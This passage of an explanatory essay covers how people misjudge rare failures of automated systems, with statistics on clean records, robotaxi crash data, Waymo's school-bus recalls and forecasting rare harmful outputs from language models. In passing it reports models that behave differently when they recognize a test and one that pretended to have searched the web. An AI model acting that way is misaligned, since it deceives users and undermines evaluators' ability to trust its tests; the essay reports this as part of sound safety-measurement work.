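Together, the 1,000 people would see about 200 failures in 200,000 uses, which matches the true rate. But if they went by their own records, most would underestimate the danger and a minority would greatly overestimate it, even if everyone remembered and reasoned well. They would have to pool their records to tell that they had all used the same machine.

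This is sampling error, which affects even an unbiased person. A biased person might also give too little weight to a failure they did see, perhaps because it happened long ago. Or they might treat a record of no failures as proof that the machine cannot fail. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since a machine that fails on average once in 500 uses has a 67 percent chance of getting through 200 uses without failing.

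Researchers can separate sampling error from other causes by making sure that people's samples contain the rare event about as often as its true probability implies. If sampling error were the whole explanation, people who learned from such samples should choose the same way as people who read the description. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) examined this in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*, which covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on a description, but some of it remained even when sampling error had almost disappeared. The researchers also found signs that people weigh probabilities differently after experience than after a description, at least when choosing between a risky option and a safe one.

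These two errors need different remedies. Publishing a fleet's whole record makes up for the small number of trips any one rider has taken. It does less for riders who know the figures but still give more weight to their own smooth trips.

### Abandoning a machine after one mistake

The 164 people in the table who saw exactly one failure could easily make the opposite error. Suppose people doing the job by hand fail once in 400 attempts, so the machine is two and a half times as reliable. These 164 people have seen it fail once in 200 uses, which makes it look twice as bad as doing the job by hand, but they will be less safe if they give it up.

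People also stop using machines for reasons that sampling cannot explain. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

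People can also become less willing to rely on a human after a harmless mistake. In the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues, every schedule ended up valid, but people were less willing to reuse an advisor whose error had needed correcting. Similarly, a robotaxi that makes an awkward but harmless stop may lose more trust than one with a dangerous fault that has not yet appeared.

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) let people choose whether to use a guide robot in each of two virtual mazes. When the robot had performed poorly in the first maze, 53 percent fewer people said they trusted it in the second. Wagner reports that the share of people who chose to follow it fell by 50 percent when the researchers presented the maze as an emergency, but by only 30 percent when they offered a cash bonus for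 speed. Some people who no longer trusted the robot kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none.

People had to recognize a failure before it could affect their trust. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. If people can take that long to notice that a robot is lost, they could easily miss a fault that does not affect where it goes.

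A robot can also regain trust without improving. *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) reports on a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. After the robot made a mistake, an apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust it could each persuade people to follow it. These worked when the robot was asking for trust again, but not immediately after the mistake.

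### Drivers who supervise their cars

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Drivers may go weeks without needing to intervene, so they are in much the same position as the people watching the gauges, with phone use as the competing task. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) named self-driving cars as a near-term setting where overtrust could become a problem.

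Field studies have found that drivers pay less attention the longer they use partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers cars with partial automation and filmed them driving for a month. In the results, published in 2020, drivers who used Volvo's system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The groups were small, with ten people driving the Volvo, but these were ordinary trips on public roads, where drivers had a strong reason to stay alert.

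Warnings helped only partly. In the institute's 2024 study, 14 people drove a Tesla on Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Over the weeks, they learned to respond quickly, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also did things unrelated to driving more often around the time of the warnings. The car's software treats a driver as attentive if they touch the wheel just often enough to silence an alarm, but that driver may well not be paying attention.

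In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver had Autopilot on and was reaching for his dropped phone when the car went through an intersection and hit the couple. He testified that he had expected the system to help him if he made a mistake. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. His expectation was still a clear example of overtrust, because the car's designers were relying on the driver's attention to make up for the system's limits.

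In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. It was examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. The reports cannot show how often drivers prevented a violation, because a driver who brakes in time usually has nothing to report. They do show that drivers did not prevent every serious error. Some of these drivers may have had hundreds of uneventful trips beforehand.

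## What a clean record says about rare failures

If a car has completed 1,000 trips without a serious error, that is evidence that it is safe, but it is easy to overestimate how strong that evidence is. With a few assumptions, we can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

### The limit from a failure-free record

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every use, and the uses are independent. The probability of n uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, the upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

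(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the failure rate after 1,000 clean uses could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the probability of failure. A chatbot that answered 1,000 test questions without harm could therefore still give up to 3 million harmful answers in a billion uses.

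The calculation shows only that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. There is also not necessarily a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below the limit. To get a probability that the system is safe, an observer also has to include what they believed before seeing the record.

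### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

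Reported injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the equivalent distances are only 3.9 million miles without an injury and 1.6 million without a crash. Researchers can therefore compare the crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers, as in San Francisco and Phoenix, long before they can compare death rates.

Even a fairly safe fleet would probably fail to drive 275 million miles without a death. The table shows its chances.

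| Fleet's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20% lower | 2.4 | 9% |
| 50% lower | 1.5 | 22% |
| 90% lower | 0.3 | 74% |

To show that its cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a company would usually have to count some deaths and show that there were too few to be explained by luck. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take about 5 billion miles of driving. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the safer cars. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about its square root, or 6.6. The difference of 11 deaths is about 1.6 times that amount, which is just enough for 95 percent confidence.

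Even then, the company would have only a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement, because its cars could easily be involved in a few more deaths than expected. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. Smaller improvements take far more driving to demonstrate. The expected difference in deaths grows in proportion to the miles driven, while random variation grows only with their square root, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed. Cars that were 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles.

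These figures are probably too low, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a company's benchmark would probably keep falling during testing.

### What can break the calculation

The calculation assumes that trials are independent. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 requests, made up of 100 versions each of ten requests. If the chatbot fails on either every version of a request or none, the tester has only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 0.3 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for related trials by adding a second unknown to the model, the probability that a system fails a trial right after failing the previous one.

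The software also has to stay the same for a clean record to remain good evidence. Companies update it constantly, often for the better, since they can fix a fault found in one car across the whole fleet. But Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that even a small change can alter a system's behavior enough that earlier evidence no longer represents it.

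A clean test record is good evidence about rare failures only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. A car that drives a million miles on dry highways without a failure probably has a low failure rate on dry highways, but its record is weak evidence about how it would do on snowy city streets. Matching the conditions is harder with language models, because some of them behave differently when they seem to recognize a test.

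Finally, testers have to decide the length of the test in advance. A company that restarts its count after every failure gives its system another chance to pass by luck. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. An advertisement that counts miles since the last crash would be misleading for the same reason. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which testers extend a test that has not yet given the result they wanted.

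### Adding knowledge of the design

Engineers usually know something about a self-driving car's safety before it goes on the road. For example, they may have thoroughly checked a simple monitor that can stop the car if the main software fails. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with the driving record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people could justify all those numbers, and made-up ones can make the car look safer than it is.

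*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a form of conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the least favorable probabilities that fit them.

In one example, the engineers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and an assessor is 90 percent confident that they have succeeded. In the least favorable case, the other 10 percent of the probability falls just above the human rate, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to rule out. If p is the human rate and ε is the engineers' target, then after n miles without a death

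odds of acceptable safety = earlier odds × exp((p − ε) × n)

The exponential is the clean record's likelihood ratio, the number by which the record multiplies the assessor's odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 (90 percent confidence) and needs 19 to 1 (95 percent), a ratio of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10 percent confidence needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

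The shorter test is therefore only as trustworthy as the reasons for the initial 90 percent. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn expert opinion or experience with earlier vehicles into such a number. Until there is one, they recommend treating all failure rates as equally likely at the start, which in practice means returning to the rule of three.

A strong initial belief can also make the test much longer if people die. Suppose the cars are involved in 43 deaths, about the number expected in Kalra and Paddock's 5-billion-mile example. The assessor who began with 90 percent confidence would then need 79 billion miles to show that the death rate is at least 20 percent below the human rate. That assessor was optimistic mainly because of a belief that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, which is hard to reconcile with so many deaths.

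Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much a clean record counts after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. The new version can need more miles because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's design and has only a weaker, indirect one about the new version. The same calculation applies when a company moves its cars to a new city.

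Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish very high reliability in software unless assessors already have very strong reason to expect it. Suppose a control system is allowed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. A system 100 times worse would still have a 99.9 percent chance of running for a year without failing. A clean year is therefore only about 1.001 times as likely for a system that meets the requirement as for the worse one, so an assessor who was 90 percent confident that the system met the requirement would still be about 90 percent confident afterward.

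Predicting safety over a shorter distance takes less evidence. If all failure rates seemed equally likely at the start, then after n clean miles there is a 50 percent chance that the next n miles will also be clean, and a 91 percent chance that the next n/10 miles will be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company limits its early deployment and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

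### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and some come closer than others. One measure of closeness is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a research review, explains that a count of near misses does not by itself give the probability of a crash. Researchers can estimate that probability using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. They fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to the point of collision.

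Suppose a car drives a million miles without crashing. Its time to collision falls below 2 seconds 1,000 times, below 1.5 seconds 100 times and below 1 second ten times, so the count drops tenfold with each half-second. If this pattern continues, the time will fall below half a second about once per million miles and reach zero, meaning a crash, about once per 10 million. From the clean record alone, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three crashes per million miles, 30 times the rate the pattern predicts.

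According to the review, Anis and colleagues used near misses recorded by automated vehicles' sensors to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

This kind of extrapolation works only if crashes have the same causes as near misses. If a car is sometimes a little slow to brake, it will have many close calls for each crash, and the curve will reflect the danger. But if its software occasionally fails to detect a cyclist at all, the car may hit one at full speed after years of comfortable margins. If researchers rely on what the car detected, the near-miss data may also omit close calls with cyclists it failed to detect.

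Hard braking is even more difficult to interpret. A car that rarely brakes hard may be keeping a safe distance, or it may be failing to detect things it should brake for.

We could also try to estimate fatal crashes from minor ones. A car that avoids minor crashes will probably avoid many fatal ones too, so we may not need to wait for hundreds of millions of miles without a death. But the ratio of minor to fatal crashes among human drivers may not apply to software. Kalra and Paddock report, for example, that drunk driving is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Software's fatal mistakes will have other causes, which may not produce minor crashes first.

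### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Testers can put a language model in exactly the same situation thousands of times, which helps them estimate how close it comes to failing even when it behaves well. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying if someone asks again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability and estimates how high it will be for the riskiest request in a much larger set than the one tested.

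They first convert each elicitation probability, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is often close to a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer requests. In the invented example below, each hundredfold increase in the number of requests halves the exponent of the highest probability, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, then to 10⁻².

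| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measurement |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

If the tester sent each of the 1,000 requests once, the model would almost certainly refuse them all. But among 10 million requests, we would expect to find one that the model would comply with a tenth of the time.

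Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the models and sample sizes, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

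Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because that takes little compute. This can miss other, equally harmful wordings. The researchers also drew their test requests and simulated deployment requests from the same source, and real users' requests may differ from both.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can be systematically too low. They used toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested.

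Such errors may come from a rare kind of request that is missing from the test. If one prompt in 100 million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, a test with a million prompts will probably include none, but a deployment with 10 billion will include about 100 such prompts. As with the undetected cyclist, the ordinary cases may give no hint of the problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But when they left out a safeguard in one experiment, the forecasts improved while the model's highest probability of revealing a secret password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

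Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one specific text. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, that share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. One refusal is a clean record of only one trial, so the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is still 95 percent.

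To generate fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model that they had deliberately made less safe. They weighted each answer by how much more or less likely it was to come from the original model. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Betschinske and colleagues suggest that it could also allow shorter road tests on deliberately difficult routes, but they found no study that had tried it.

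Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who tries only one wording may therefore miss most of the risk. Testing several wordings is more informative here than in the earlier example, where the chatbot treated them all alike.

Estimates are even less reliable for the rarest answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Some methods often estimated the probability as exactly zero because they never found an input that produced the output. Another tended to overestimate, which may be preferable when a missed danger would be worse than a false alarm.

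Another option is to test a model on a very large number of ordinary conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates of misbehavior correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times higher than predicted. Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same.

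After GPT-5.4's release, the team examined about 700,000 real replies and found no new type of misbehavior. They concluded that any new type probably occurred in less than about 0.003 percent of replies. This limit is higher than the 0.0004 percent given by the rule of three because the team allowed for up to ten types that their audit might have missed, each appearing fewer than ten times. A rate just below their limit would still mean nearly 30,000 cases in a billion replies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. If the conversations were independent, the chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

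### When ordinary conduct is informative

A clean record is good evidence against a rare fault if it covers conditions that could trigger the fault and is long enough that an unsafe system would probably have failed. One person's 1,000 clean trips in a self-driving car can be good evidence against a fault that appears once in 100 trips, but not against one that appears once in a million. A large fleet can make enough trips to test for the rarer fault, if its software and driving conditions remain comparable.

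A shorter record can also be informative if the rare failure is an extreme case of something that varies in everyday use, such as how late a car brakes. An observer then has to measure how close the system came to failing, not just whether it failed. A pedestrian can sometimes see that a car braked later than it should have, but a chatbot's user usually sees only the refusal, which can look the same whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in ten or one in a billion.

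## Waymo's driving style and its safety record

Waymo's robotaxis have driven enough miles for researchers to calculate how often they crash, and their driving style has changed noticeably over that time. We can therefore check, at least roughly, whether their safety record changed with their driving style.

### From polite to assertive

For years, people in San Francisco knew Waymo's cars as the most polite drivers on the road. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how a Waymo that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other car go first. One regular passenger avoided taking Waymos downtown after sitting in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

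By late 2025, people were describing less cautious driving. A driver following two Waymos through a tunnel saw them change lanes together, which she had never seen anyone do there. Police in nearby San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Another Waymo went through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. A pedestrian said a Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

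Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Ludwick said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for Waymo to expand in San Francisco. He would not discuss particular violations, but said the cars are designed to respect the rules of the road.

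The passenger who had avoided Waymos downtown now takes them there, although she sometimes finds that they pass very close to other cars. She seems to prefer the bolder style, unlike the passengers in earlier experiments who trusted defensive driving more.

These are anecdotes, but the company has confirmed that it changed the software. They do not show how much more often the cars now go first, or exactly when the change began.

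### The crash record of the cautious cars

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers from 2021 to 2024, before the change that Bindley reported. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in those years and had 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 percent below the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which works out to about 4 per million miles.

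At the human rate, the cars would have had about 200 crashes, so the difference is far too large to be luck.

It was harder to make sure that the two counts covered the same kinds of crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. But human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and kept the 22 percent that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

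Other researchers might have chosen differently which crashes to count. But the method probably makes human drivers look safer than they are, because it counts Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, while real people often leave crashes unreported to avoid higher insurance premiums.

The study cannot show whether other companies' cars are equally safe, because only Waymo had disclosed its mileage. The researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, but they could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. They also relied on Waymo's own figures for how far its cars had driven.

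A common complaint about cautious cars is that other drivers run into the back of them. Per mile, this happened to Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than to human drivers. Waymo's rate of other crashes was even further below the human rate, so these collisions made up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes as they did for human drivers (0.60/0.32, or 1.9). Someone reading Waymo's crash reports would therefore see a lot of them and might well blame the cars' caution.

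The complaint about hesitation could still be partly right, since Waymo's cars might have been hit even less often if they had hesitated less. But they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. This is the clearest sign that caution helped, because keeping a longer distance and braking early would directly prevent such crashes.

### The record after the change

Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. Its cars had about three, or 95 percent fewer. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes with any reported injury, close to the 81 percent that IIHS found for the earlier years.

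The two sources agree less well about individual cities.

| City | All police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury, through June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Waymo had only just started operating in Austin during the IIHS study, so the Austin result is based on few miles. The columns also cover different kinds of crashes.

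Much of the variation in Waymo's column comes from the crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's cars had similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but its estimate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Both adjustments are reasonable. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

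Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. It also gives no separate figure for fatal crashes, which the company says would require more miles. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if the fleet has had no deaths.

The company has published similar figures before, including an update in June 2026 (Waymo (2026)) that covered the period through March.

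| Figures | Driverless miles | Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted by Bindley in December 2025 | 100 million | 91% |
| Through March 2026 | More than 220 million | 94% |
| Through June 2026 | 271 million | 95% |

So the reduction did not shrink after the cars became more assertive. Most of these miles are recent, so a recent decline in safety would probably show in the cumulative figure. Subtracting the March figures from the June ones gives about 28 injury crashes in the spring of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 160, which is again a reduction of a little over 80 percent.

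This is good evidence that the newer cars are still much safer than human drivers on city streets, but much weaker evidence of how the change in driving style affected safety.

One reason is that serious crashes are so rare. The figures imply a total of about three through March and still about three through June, so there were probably none in the roughly 50 million miles in between. The chance of no serious crashes over those miles was about 50 percent if the rate had stayed the same and about 25 percent if it had doubled, a likelihood ratio of only 2.

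Other things changed at the same time. A software update can make a car better at detecting cyclists as well as bolder at stop signs. Waymo expanded its service in the San Francisco Bay Area and began serving more airports, and its newer figures include Atlanta. Better detection may have made up for a riskier style, or the new style may have made the cars safer, perhaps because other drivers found them easier to predict.

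Waymo combines the results from all its software versions because separating the versions would leave too few crashes in each group. To isolate the effect of driving style, the company would have to run the same software with a cautious and an assertive setting, randomly assigned to cars on the same streets. Even then, it would need a great many miles to detect a difference in serious crashes.

### The costs of caution

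A car that waits too readily can cause trouble for other road users. SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Seemingly Go Off The Rails In San Francisco* mentions earlier reports of Waymos that stalled and blocked traffic. A blocked lane is mostly a nuisance, but it becomes dangerous if drivers pull into the oncoming lane to get past.

Crash statistics miss some of this harm. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but not crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. It would leave out the chain-reaction crash behind a stopped Waymo in Denver, unless one of the cars also hit the Waymo. Police data likewise leave out human drivers who stop and cause a crash that doesn't touch their own car, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But if Waymos stop unexpectedly more often than people do, the comparison will understate the harm.

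People can also exploit a car that always gives way. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, analyzed this using game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians who step out in front of a car save time if it stops, but may be injured or killed if it doesn't. It makes sense to step out only if

value of the time saved > chance that the car does not stop × cost of being hit

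Human drivers may be distracted or drunk, so the risk of being hit is usually high enough to keep people on the curb. A car that always stops removes that risk, so people can cross whenever they like. Millard-Ball concluded that cautious driverless cars could make city neighborhoods better for pedestrians, but that slow progress through traffic could also discourage people from using the cars.

His argument is theoretical, and Bindley's examples of people benefiting from Waymo's politeness mainly involve other drivers. But it points to a way a reputation for caution could increase the harm from a rare failure. Suppose a car fails to stop for one in a million people who step out in front of it. If its reputation leads ten times as many people to step out, it will hit ten times as many at the same failure rate.

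### School buses

Waymo's cars also had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses, and in 2025 it led some of them to drive past school buses while children were getting on or off. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back.

*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22. A Waymo came out of a side street and stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

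Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars treated school buses as priority vehicles and tried not to hold them up. This had apparently caused no trouble until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

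The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with this fault. It had already installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. The recall report doesn't connect the fault with the effort to make the cars more assertive, although both involved deciding when a waiting car should move.

Many of the incidents were in Austin. The school district had documented 19 of them by late November and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when students were traveling to and from school, according to an email from NHTSA (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

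The violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructs one from January 12, 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo on a four-lane Austin street was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software then sent the company's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No." The Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed.

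The car looked very careful until it got an answer. It stopped before anyone else did, stayed put while others drove on, and checked with a human. But asking for help made the car safer only if the person gave the right answer. Waymo's software fix was meant for a different problem, so it may have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the evidence, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause of this or the other incidents. The agency later added a March 25 violation to the investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

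In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had adequately fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police do not cite every violation.

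School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district had recorded thousands of school bus violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). We can't tell from the published counts whether he is right, because we would also need to know what share of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus were Waymos. Suppose Waymos committed 24 of 4,000 violations, or 0.6 percent. If they made up 2 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, they would be much safer than human drivers, but if they made up 0.2 percent, they would commit violations at three times the average rate.

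None of the known school-bus violations led to a collision, so Waymo's crash figures do not include them. The violations resemble near misses, and they show a danger that a low crash rate could hide.

### Other stops that were too short

Two later recalls also involved cars that reacted cautiously to a hazard but did not do enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) describes how, on faster roads, a Waymo might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it could not safely cross. A passenger would have felt the car brake and could reasonably have concluded that it was dealing with the water.

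Waymo's two late-November recalls, one over manually controlled intersections and the other over closed freeway lanes, appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that some cars did not stay stopped when police officers signaled them to by hand, and that Waymo was still working on a fix. The freeway recall followed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury.

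Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California has banned Waymo from freeways since November 11 because its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. For now, the company's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways altogether. This caution is effective, but nobody can see it in the way a car drives.

### What a bystander could have learned

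Between 2023 and late 2025, Waymo's cars began to look much less careful, while their crash record stayed about the same. Someone who decided from the cars' politeness in 2023 that they were safer than human drivers would have been right about their crash rate. If that person had changed their mind in late 2025 after seeing a Waymo dart through a four-way stop, they would probably have been wrong, at least about crashes on city streets. This is one company and one change in style, so it cannot show that style and safety are unrelated.

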